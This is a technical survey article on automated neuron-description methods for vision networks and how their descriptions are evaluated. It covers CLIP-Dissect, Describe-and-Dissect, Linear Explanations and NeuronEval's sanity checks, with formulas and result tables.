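# Neuron descriptions and their evaluation in Lily Weng's lab at UC San Diego, from Describe-and-Dissect to the 2026 crowdsourced comparison

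## What a neuron description is, and how Describe-and-Dissect writes one

Automated neuron description is a branch of interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks. Its methods produce a short text describing the inputs that a single neuron responds to. Lily Weng's Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab at the University of California San Diego has published several such methods since 2022, and later began testing whether neuron descriptions, including its own, are true.

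A neural network computes its output in layers, each made up of many neurons. For each input, a neuron produces one number, called its activation. In image networks, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is a grid of numbers with one for each region of the image. Researchers average the grid into a single value. Training adjusts millions of weights automatically, so nobody chooses what a neuron will respond to. After training, one neuron may activate on dogs and another on stripes. A polysemantic neuron activates on several unrelated things.

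To find out what a neuron does, researchers run a probing dataset of images through the network, record the neuron's activations and look at the images that activate it most. If most of those show dogs, "dog" is a plausible description. People can do this well by eye, but slowly, and even a modest network has thousands of neurons. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) gives the usual reasons for wanting descriptions at that scale, which are that people who use a network in safety-critical tasks need grounds for trusting it and that looking inside can reveal biases and failures. Researchers now describe parts of language models too. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods for describing neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, which are units that an auxiliary network extracts from a model's activations.

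### Picking a word from a list

The first automated method was Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people marked the pixels where each of a fixed set of concepts appears. For a given neuron, the method stretches the activation grid to the size of the image and keeps only the places where activation is in the neuron's top 0.5%. It then compares that region with the region people marked for, say, "dog", using intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with each count summed over the whole dataset. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector of the concept. This threshold is lenient, since the two regions can differ on almost 96% of their combined area. A bigger limitation is that every new concept needs new pixel labels, and a neuron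 that responds to something outside Broden cannot get a correct label.

Oikarinen and Weng removed the need for labelled images with CLIP-Dissect. Their method uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, to score each probing image against each of the 20,000 most common English words. It also records the neuron's activation on each image, then gives the neuron the word whose scores across the images best match those activations.

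The choice of word depends heavily on how the match is measured. Each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for one class, so the two researchers could check whether the method gave it the right name. They tested this on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, using the class names as the list. Cosine similarity between column and activations found the right name for 15.9% of the neurons, while a measure called SoftWPMI found it for 95.0%. SoftWPMI uses only the hundred images that activate the neuron most strongly, and it gives lower scores to words that would also fit the images of many other neurons.

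Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a label fitted the ten images that activated a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57. Words drawn at random from the list of candidate labels averaged 2.61, so in practice the scale for ratings of this kind starts well above 1. Oikarinen and Weng also found that labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label.

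The limits of the vocabulary led to the next method. A neuron in the middle of a network may respond to a texture in a certain colour, or to a type of scene, that no single word describes. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early neuron "zebra", though the neuron probably detected stripes. MILAN, a 2022 method, writes free text, but it needs a captioning model trained on human descriptions of 20,000 neurons, and its descriptions can be wrong for networks unlike the ones those neurons came from.

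### Describe-and-Dissect, step by step

In *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024), Bai, Iyer and colleagues set out to describe neurons in free text without training anything. They chained three existing models: BLIP, which captions images; GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI; and Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. All three are long out of date, so the results are best read as a record of what was possible in 2024. The journal version came out in 2025 as *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*.

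Neuron 312, in the second of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers, can serve as the example. The probing dataset combines ImageNet's validation set with Broden. Describe-and-Dissect takes the images that activate the neuron most strongly and locates the activation in each one. It sets a threshold using a standard formula for separating foreground from background, then draws boxes around the regions above that threshold. The largest boxes that do not overlap too much become new images in the probing dataset. These crops keep the captioning model from describing parts of a picture that had no effect on the neuron. The dataset also keeps the full images, because a crop can remove context needed to identify the concept. For one neuron in the first block, the crops led only to "blue", while the full images led to "aquatic".

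BLIP then generates a caption for each of the strongest images, including crops. GPT-3.5 shortens the captions and identifies what they have in common. Its prompt specifies a label of one to five words that covers "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities, and includes two worked examples. In one, the captions mention red objects, including a tractor, a dress and a spool of cable, and the sample answer is "red-themed scenes". Summarising the captions matters because each one describes only one of the many images a neuron responds to. When Bai and colleagues left out this step, they got the label "pile of oranges" for a neuron that responds to the colour orange.

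The condensing step runs until there are five candidate descriptions. For neuron 312, the first was "Visual Elements", which could describe any picture, and another was "colorful festive settings".

To choose among the five candidates, the method uses Stable Diffusion to make ten images for each. The network processes all fifty, and the method ranks them by how strongly they activate neuron 312, with rank 1 for the strongest. New images are useful because the probing images may share an accidental feature that appears in the captions but doesn't affect the neuron. Images made from the text alone are less likely to share that feature, so they should activate the neuron if the candidate is right and not if it is wrong.

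The scoring rule combines two quantities. Let *r*₁ to *r*₅ be the five best ranks among the ten images of candidate *j*. The activation score is

*A*(*j*) = −(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + *r*₃² + *r*₄² + *r*₅²) / 5

Counting only the five best ranks limits the harm from a few badly generated pictures. The method then places the candidates in order of *A*, from *p*(*j*) = 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. The other quantity, *S*(*j*), is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the real images that activated the neuron most and those of the candidate's generated images that did. The final score is

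score(*j*) = (5 − *p*(*j*)) × *S*(*j*)

and the highest score wins. Neuron 312 ended up as "colorful festive settings".

In an invented example, one candidate's best images rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, so that *A* = −20.6, and another's rank 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, so that *A* = −56.4. They place first and second, with multipliers of 4 and 3. If their similarities are 0.60 and 0.85, their scores are 2.40 and 2.55, so the second candidate wins even though the first candidate's images activated the neuron most. Because the ranks are relative, the rule picks a winner even if all five candidates are poor, and it doesn't require the winning images to activate the neuron as strongly as real ones do.

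The selection step, the only one that tests a description on new inputs, raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5. Bai and colleagues compared the selected description with the first candidate for 50 neurons from each of ResNet-50's four blocks, with two ratings per neuron. Selection made no difference in the first block, and the largest gain was 0.24, in the third. Most of the quality, as people rated it, was therefore already there once GPT-3.5 had condensed the captions. The choice of scoring rule mattered even less. In a separate comparison, the plain average of the ranks got 3.95 and the combined rule 3.93.

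Describe-and-Dissect was slower than CLIP-Dissect. It needed about 39 seconds per neuron on one graphics processor, whereas CLIP-Dissect had labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes. The lab also produced two related methods, SAND (Srinivas, WACV 2025) and Audio Network Dissection (ICML 2024), the second of which is for networks that process sound. Outside the lab, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since made checking a proposed concept against the neuron a central part of their method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*.

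### What the crowd workers preferred

The main evidence for Describe-and-Dissect is a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. It covered 800 neurons of ResNet-50 (200 from each block) and 200 neurons of ResNet-18, a smaller network for recognising places. Three workers judged each neuron. Each worker saw the ten images that activated the neuron most strongly and four descriptions, each from a different method. They rated every description from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), then picked the best one.

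| Method | ResNet-50: mean rating | ResNet-50: chosen as best | ResNet-18: mean rating | ResNet-18: chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.71% | 3.33 | 12.62% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.29% | 3.14 | 13.32% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.11% | 3.52 | 19.39% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.89% | 4.14 | 54.67% |

The lead is large and extends across the network. In the layer-by-layer results in the first version of *Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), the method ranked first in all eight blocks, with a mean rating above 4 in each.

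Bai and colleagues advise readers to take such comparisons "with a grain of salt" and list several reasons for caution. They discarded every response in which the worker's favourite was not among the descriptions that worker had rated highest, leaving 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18. They also selected the ten images using their own method's procedure, which sorts by average activation. Sorting by peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

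The ratings also depend on the raters. Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions for the first block of ResNet-50 averaged 4.16 in the crowd study but 3.54 in the test of the selection step, which used volunteer raters and a smaller sample of neurons. This 0.62 gap is larger than the 0.48 gap between Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect in the table. Comparisons within the crowd study still hold because the same workers rated all four methods. But a score of 4.15 out of 5 doesn't mean much by itself, and the method placed lower in the lab's larger 2026 comparison.

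A more serious weakness is that the workers saw only the ten images that activated the neuron most strongly. A description that is too general fits all ten, so these images cannot reveal the problem. Describe-and-Dissect tends to write such descriptions. It prompts for what most captions share, and on a neuron with no clear theme it produces labels like "patterned items".

### Checks against a known answer

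Descriptions of final-layer neurons can be scored without human raters, because each neuron has a true class name to compare with its description. Bai and colleagues measured this similarity with two models that turn text into lists of numbers. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.760 with one model and 0.459 with the other, while MILAN scored 0.708 and 0.279. The researchers left out CLIP-Dissect, reasoning that its word list might contain the right answer and give it an unfair advantage.

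Oikarinen and Weng, however, had already tested CLIP-Dissect the same way, using the list of 20,000 common words, and it scored 0.790 and 0.526. MILAN's figures are identical in both papers, so the numbers are comparable. The objection about unfairness has some merit, because many ImageNet classes are ordinary nouns, and hidden neurons may well need phrases where final-layer neurons need only a name. Still, the older and much faster method came closer to the known answers, so this test does not support the crowd's strong preference for Describe-and-Dissect.

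Bai and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help find neurons that detect a given class. They took classes from image collections on which ResNet-50 had not trained, found the neuron in its last block whose description was closest to the class name, and used that neuron's activation to detect the class. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, neurons found through Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.70 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and those found through MILAN averaged 0.59. This is better evidence than a rating of top images, because the neuron has to separate the class from everything else in the collection. Unfortunately, the comparison includes no other method.

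For hidden neurons, the closest thing to a set of correct answers was MILANNOTATIONS, the human-written descriptions used to build MILAN. It has three descriptions per neuron, each by a different person. Bai and colleagues selected 103 neurons of ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar. They measured how close each method's descriptions came to the human ones, and included a dummy method that labeled every neuron "depictions" for comparison.

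Averaged over all layers, the dummy description "depictions" scored higher than MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect on all three measures of text similarity. On the CLIP-based measure it scored 0.786, and Describe-and-Dissect came second with 0.777. In the last block, Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher than the dummy on two of the three measures. The cause of the dummy's high scores seems to be disagreement among the annotators. Their descriptions of the same neuron were hardly more similar to one another (0.788) than to "depictions". When annotators disagree this much, a vague word that is fairly similar to all their descriptions scores higher than a precise one that matches only one annotator's. Bai and colleagues concluded that the dataset cannot serve as ground truth. Their dummy is also an easy test for any other way of scoring descriptions, because a score that ranks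 a label with no content highest does not measure whether descriptions are true.

### The fishing neurons

The journal version adds a case meant to show that descriptions are useful in practice. It uses a ResNet-50 that sorts EuroSAT satellite images into ten kinds of land cover, such as forest, highway and river, with 95.26% accuracy. Bai and colleagues described every neuron in the network's last block, counted the most common labels, and then removed groups of neurons by label to see how the accuracy changed.

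The most common label was "fishing", which was given to 41.65% of the neurons. Removing all of these neurons left the accuracy on each of the ten classes unchanged to two decimal places. Another 29.74% had labels related to pink or purple, and removing those neurons cut the average accuracy to 24.33%. Accuracy fell to zero on six classes, including forest and residential. Bai and colleagues interpret this as a spurious correlation, with the network relying on colours that have nothing to do with land cover.

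The experiment does not fully support that reading. The printed results include no control that removes the same number of neurons at random, and losing almost a third of a block might wreck the network regardless of how its neurons are labeled. In the same paper, removing a random half of one layer's neurons from a different land-cover model, with the final classifier held fixed, cut accuracy from 71.63% to 47.0%. That second experiment gives better evidence for the descriptions because it compares label-based removal with random removal. Using the labels to choose which neurons to remove, and keeping those whose labels resembled others in the layer, left accuracy between 2.5 and 6.5 points higher than random removal did in all five layers.

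Removing the fishing neurons had an effect of exactly zero, which suggests that they hardly activate on satellite images. The probing dataset for this network also contained ImageNet and Broden, so the images that activated these neurons most may well have been ordinary photographs. "Fishing" may describe those photographs fairly, or it may not describe anything in particular. The removal experiment doesn't show which is true, because it measures how much the network depends on a group of neurons, and the result would have been the same under any other label. One could test directly whether the second group responds to pink and purple by recolouring satellite images and watching the activations.

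## Linear Explanations: describing everything a neuron responds to

CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect all describe a neuron from the images that activate it most. Such a description covers most of what the neuron does only if those images account for most of the neuron's effect on the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that they account for very little of it.

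### How much the strongest images matter

The two researchers set one channel of ResNet-50 to zero, ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the network and recorded what changed. They repeated this for every channel. For each image, they defined the neuron's impact as

*I* = (ΔAcc − Δ*L*) / 2

ΔAcc is an image's score divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. The score is 1 if the network gets the image right only with the neuron, −1 if it does so only without the neuron, and 0 otherwise. Δ*L* is the change in loss as a fraction of the total loss. The loss on an image is high when the network gives the right class a low probability, so a positive impact means the neuron helps.

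Next, they sorted the images by how strongly they activate the neuron. Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total effect that falls on the strongest fraction β of them:

TI(β) = (sum of |*I*| over the strongest fraction β) / (sum of |*I*| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives averages over neurons, and its last column shows each share of the effect divided by the share of images.

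| Strongest images | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block | Effect per image, relative to average (all layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.258% | 0.319% | 8.6 |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.52% | 2.01% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% | 3.1 |
| Top half | 77.5% | 84.6% | 1.5 |

MILAN uses 15 images and CLIP-Dissect uses 100, so their descriptions are based on images that account for only about 0.3% and 1.5% of the effect. Still, one of those images accounts for about eight times as much of the effect as an average image, so they are the best ones to look at when only a few can be examined. The weaker half of the dataset accounts for less than a quarter of the effect.

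Setting a channel to zero probably exaggerates the role of weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng's formulas for neurons in the last block include a constant, usually between 0.4 and 0.55, which is the predicted activation when none of the listed concepts is present. Zeroing the channel removes this baseline for every image, and Top Impact counts the resulting changes even where the neuron has detected nothing. Replacing the activation with its average would have reduced the problem. Top Impact also sums absolute values, so small helpful and harmful changes add up instead of cancelling out.

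Other work supports the general finding, though. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) had already observed that networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions, and that a neuron's description changes with the range. They divided the activations into five ranges and described each separately, which can take 15 concepts for one neuron.

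### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron's whole range of responses with a single formula, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The numbers are weights, and each word stands for the probability that the image contains that concept.

The method starts with a table *P*, which has a row for each concept and a column for each image. Each entry is the probability that the concept is present. One version, LE (Label), fills the table from the dataset's own class labels, together with broader categories such as "mammal". The other, LE (SigLIP), uses SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP. SigLIP learned to judge each text separately, which suits images that contain several things at once. Its raw scores are not probabilities, so the researchers convert them with

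*P* = σ(*a* · *s* + *a* · *b*)

where *s* is the similarity between text and image, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They choose *a* and *b* so that the results match ImageNet's labels as closely as possible. The concepts are class names, Broden's labels and common English nouns, 8,438 in all.

The second step is a regression on 70% of the images. Let *q* be the list of the neuron's activations. The method looks for weights *w* that make this quantity small:

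‖*w*ᵀ*P* − *q*‖² + λ [0.005 ‖*w*‖₂² + 0.99 ‖*w*‖₁]

The first term is the squared error of the predicted activations, over images that activate the neuron weakly as well as strongly. The bracket penalises large weights. Its main part, ‖*w*‖₁, is the sum of their absolute values, and penalising that sum pushes most weights to exactly zero.

This still leaves too many concepts to read, so a greedy search makes the final selection. It tries the ten concepts with the highest weights, fits a small regression with each, and keeps the one that best predicts activations on another 10% of the images. It then adds more concepts one at a time in the same way, stopping at ten or when no addition raises the correlation by more than 0.02. The last 20% of the images are held out for testing. After half an hour of preparation for the whole dataset, each neuron takes about four seconds, compared with 39 for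 Describe-and-Dissect.

The search improves accuracy only slightly. Keeping the five concepts with the highest weights gave SigLIP descriptions a correlation of 0.3767, and the search gave 0.3772 with slightly fewer concepts. Its advantage is that it gives longer descriptions to more complicated neurons.

Neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last block is one of the complicated ones. Oikarinen and Weng divided its activation range into eight equal parts and counted which classes appeared in each. Snow and skiing dominate the upper parts, and dog-like animals the lower ones. Methods that look only at the top find the snow and miss the dogs. The label-based formula begins

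2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled

For a photograph with probabilities of 0.90 for snowmobile, 0.20 for ski and 0.10 for sled, these terms predict an activation of 2.50 + 0.52 + 0.20 = 3.22. If a dog term had a weight of 0.80 (an invented figure, like the probabilities), a clear picture of a dog indoors, with a dog probability of 0.95, would have a predicted activation of 0.76, which is in the lower range. Adding the same dog to the snowmobile photograph would raise its prediction to 3.98, because the formula only adds terms together. The real neuron may not add in this way. Its two roles may also be more closely related than they look, since ImageNet has a class for dog sleds.

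### Testing a description by predicting activations

A formula like this predicts an activation for every image, so it can be tested on images that weren't used to write it. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method, called simulation, for language models in 2023. They had GPT-4 write a description of a neuron and then use it to predict activations on five to ten new passages of text. Oikarinen and Weng replaced GPT-4 with a SigLIP model, which requires little enough compute to run on all 10,000 held-out ImageNet images. SigLIP estimates the probability of each concept in the description, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. A one-phrase description counts as a single concept with a weight of 1.

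The model that makes the predictions should differ from the one that helped write the description. Otherwise, a word that the model misunderstands could still score well, because the same misunderstanding would shape the prediction. Oikarinen and Weng used two SigLIP models, but models from one family may share mistakes. When they switched to a CLIP model for the predictions, the score of LE (SigLIP) on ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, and its lead over LE (Label) halved. It still came first, so using SigLIP for the predictions inflated its score but was not the only reason it led.

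The main score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, a measure that later passed the lab's sanity checks. The averages below cover all neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network. The two vision transformers (ViTs) process an image as a sequence of patches. Network Dissection and MILAN need a grid of activations, which only the two ResNets provide here.

| Network (training data) | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | LE (Label) | LE (SigLIP) |
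|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | – | – | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | – | – | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 |

Linear Explanations score highest in every comparison, but the evaluation favours them. The regression learns to predict activations across the whole dataset, which is what the score measures, while the older methods are designed to describe only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. A low score for CLIP-Dissect therefore means that its label leaves out much of the neuron's behaviour, though the label may still be right about the top images.

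The scores are also low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.377 means that the description accounts for about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activations (0.377²). In the first three blocks of ResNet-50, the average scores drop to between 0.22 and 0.27. This may be partly because SigLIP scores whole images, while early neurons respond to small regions.

The second score, ablation scoring, measures whether the predictions could stand in for the neuron. The researchers replace its real activations with the predicted ones, after rescaling, and see how far the network's loss moves on each image. They compare this with the effect of replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

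score = 1 − (Σ |*L*(predicted) − *L*(original)|) / (Σ |*L*(average) − *L*(original)|)

Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. In the last block of ResNet-50, MILAN scored 0.014, Network Dissection 0.017, CLIP-Dissect 0.022, LE (Label) 0.043 and LE (SigLIP) 0.073. Even with the best descriptions, the predicted activations disturbed the network about 93% as much as the average did, so the descriptions are nearly useless as substitutes for the neurons, though they may still help readers.

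### What a longer description buys

The comparison above is between one phrase and a formula with several concepts. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues also scored a version of LE (SigLIP) limited to one concept, which separates the benefit of a better word from the benefit of more words. On ResNet-50, this version scored 0.241, compared with 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.153 for Describe-and-Dissect. Full-length descriptions, which averaged 4.66 concepts, scored 0.377 in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025).

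About a quarter of the lead over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 thus comes from choosing a better concept, and the rest from adding more concepts. The proportions are different on ViT-B/16, where one concept scores 0.297 and the full descriptions, averaging 1.82 concepts, reach 0.349. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that most neurons in that network are either easy or nearly impossible to describe, and both kinds get short formulas. They also found a few neurons with correlations above 0.9, which they saw in none of the older architectures.

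Adding more concepts to a description does not help much by itself. The 15-concept descriptions from the method of La Rosa and colleagues scored 0.151 on ResNet-50, lower than CLIP-Dissect's one-word descriptions. The method takes its vocabulary from Broden, which lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet networks distinguish.

Linear explanations are more accurate than one-concept descriptions but harder to interpret. For example, one neuron in ResNet-50 has the description 5.03 × ocarina + 2.77 × birdhouse + 2.28 × rodent + 1.98 × harmonica + 0.52. This formula can predict the neuron's activations, but it is hard to say what the neuron detects. Ocarinas, harmonicas and birdhouses all have small dark openings, and the neuron may respond to something like that, which the list of nouns has no word for. A person who noticed the common feature could replace four terms with one, but the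 regression can only select from the list. A long formula may therefore mean that the neuron is complicated or that the list lacks the right word. Longer descriptions also take more work to check because human raters have to judge every concept separately, so the lab's crowd study used the one-concept version.

### Whether neurons are the right thing to describe

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the low scores could come from poor descriptions, a poor simulator, or neurons that have no simple description. They believe the last accounts for much of the problem. If so, better methods can raise the scores only so far unless researchers describe something other than neurons.

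That was a common view at the time. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron "not … a natural unit for human understanding", because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested principal components as an alternative to neurons in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Principal components are weighted combinations of all the neurons in a layer, chosen to capture as much of the variation in activations as possible. The most important components captured more of the network's behaviour than the most important neurons did, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret.

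This result is compatible with an older experiment on the same network that seems to contradict it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) rotated AlexNet's activations into random combinations of neurons, and the number of concepts that could be matched to single units fell sharply. Neurons can be more interpretable than random combinations and less interpretable than well-chosen ones. Oikarinen and Weng found a similar pattern in ViT-B/16. Their descriptions scored 0.349 for neurons in the last block but only 0.146 for single coordinates of the residual stream, the running total that the blocks add to. Nothing in the architecture favours individual coordinates of that stream.

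In late 2026 several groups argued that neurons deserve another look, mostly on evidence from language models. The lab's experiments used vision models, so the findings do not carry over directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata also retrained the image model InceptionV1 with improvements to its architecture and found nearly every neuron in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas almost none were in the original. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends heavily on how weak an activation can be and still count. Neuron 136 responds weakly to dogs, so it could count as having one job or two depending on that cutoff.

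The companion paper also disagrees with Top Impact about where a neuron's influence lies. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model at each step, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when they activate very strongly, in roughly the top 3% of cases. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the top 2% of images carried 10% of a neuron's effect. But the experiments differ in method as well as type of network. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with one another on the same input and measured the net change in loss, whereas Top Impact compares inputs for one neuron and adds up changes in both directions. The 92.2% figure may also not be typical of language models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise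 in 23 models and found that Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons, with the lowest share in the largest model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to a language model's output instead of what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 helps produce the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of those inputs never mentions "John". Linear Explanations describe only inputs, so even a formula that predicted every activation correctly could miss what such a neuron adds to the output.

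## NeuronEval: two sanity checks for the scores given to descriptions

Describe-and-Dissect scored higher in crowd ratings and CLIP-Dissect scored higher in simulation, so which one looks better depends on how the descriptions are scored. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested the scoring methods.

### Comparing two lists

Oikarinen and colleagues based their framework, NeuronEval, on the observation that nearly every published evaluation compares two lists of numbers. One list holds the neuron's activation on each input in the probing dataset. The other, the concept vector, records whether the described concept is present in each input, or the probability that it is. Studies differ in where the concept labels come from, which inputs they use, and whether each entry stands for a whole input or a single pixel or word. They also differ in the metric, the formula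 that turns the two lists into a score. Oikarinen's team fitted the evaluations of 19 studies into this framework and compared 18 metrics, including some that no earlier study had used.

Many metrics need yes-or-no values. Researchers usually count a neuron as active on a fixed fraction of the inputs, such as the 5% with the highest activations, and count a concept as present if its probability is at least 0.5. Let *A* be the set of inputs that activate the neuron and *C* the set that contain the concept. Then

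recall = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|

precision = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

IoU = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|

where ∩ means the inputs in both sets, ∪ the inputs in either, and the bars count them. Some studies use "recall" and "precision" the other way round, because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept. Correlation needs no cut-off. With *a*ᵢ for the activation on input *i*, *c*ᵢ for its entry in the concept vector, and *ā* and *c̄* for the averages, it is

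correlation = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*)²)

Under these formulas, crowd workers measure recall when they judge whether a description fits the top images. They see only images in *A*, and recall is the share they accept. Images outside *A* don't enter the formula, so a description's score doesn't drop if it fits those as well.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron activates on the dogs and the cat.

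| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores the correct description higher than all the others.

### The two tests

The sanity checks apply the same idea to real neurons and large datasets. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept vector, damage the vector, and test whether the score drops.

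The Missing Labels Test imitates a description that is too specific by removing each positive label with a probability of one half. The Extra Labels Test imitates a description that is too general by adding positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many as before. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score falls by more than this for over 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests in eight settings, which included output and hidden neurons of image networks, units trained to detect features of birds, and output neurons of GPT-2 language models. They also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly.

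When the concept is rare, many metrics don't fall by even the 0.001 needed to pass. An invented example, not from the paper, shows why. Suppose a neuron activates on 50 of 50,000 images, which is how often a single class appears in ImageNet's validation set. The correct concept vector labels exactly those 50, so every metric below starts at 1. The Extra Labels Test then adds 50 wrong labels. The last column shows the same doubling of labels for a neuron that activates on 20,000 images.

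| Metric after doubling the labels | Neuron active on 50 images | Neuron active on 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.600 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.667 |
| Precision | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Correlation | 0.707 | 0.408 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree. Even when half the labels are wrong, the two agree on 49,950 of the 50,000 images, because almost all images have neither the activation nor the label. AUC is the chance that a random active image has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. Only 50 of the 49,950 inactive images have a wrong label, so these errors barely lower AUC. IoU and F1 leave out the images with neither activation nor label. F1 is 2|*A* ∩ *C*| / (|*A*| + |*C*|), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always ranks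 descriptions in the same order as IoU.

The results were similar for simulated neurons. AUC always passed the Extra Labels Test for ideal neurons that activate on 1 input in 100, but always failed it for those that activate on 1 in 1,000.

### Which metrics passed

The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell, averaged over the eight settings. Its last column comes from a separate test, described below, on neurons of known function.

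| Metric | What it compares | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | activations and concept values, over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | as correlation, without subtracting the averages | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | precision at every level of recall, as the cut-off for the concept varies | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | see above | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
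| IoU | see above | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| WPMI | concept values on active inputs, less a penalty for common concepts | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.800 |
| Precision | see above | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Inverse AUC | activations on a random input with the concept and one without | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| MAD | average activation with the concept and without it | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| AUC | see above | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
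| Recall | see above | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | as correlation, but half the sample consists of top inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Accuracy | see above | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |

Only the first five pass. Recall never fell in the Extra Labels Test, because adding labels cannot lower it.

Whether a metric passes depends partly on choices such as the threshold. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, would have passed on the output neurons of a vision transformer if the threshold had been 0.0001 instead of 0.001, because its figure for extra labels would have risen from 23% to 99.8%. Oikarinen and colleagues respond that the drop in balanced accuracy shrinks towards zero as concepts get rarer, so the metric would fail again on neurons with rarer concepts. F1 drops by a third for an ideal neuron, however rare the concept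 is.

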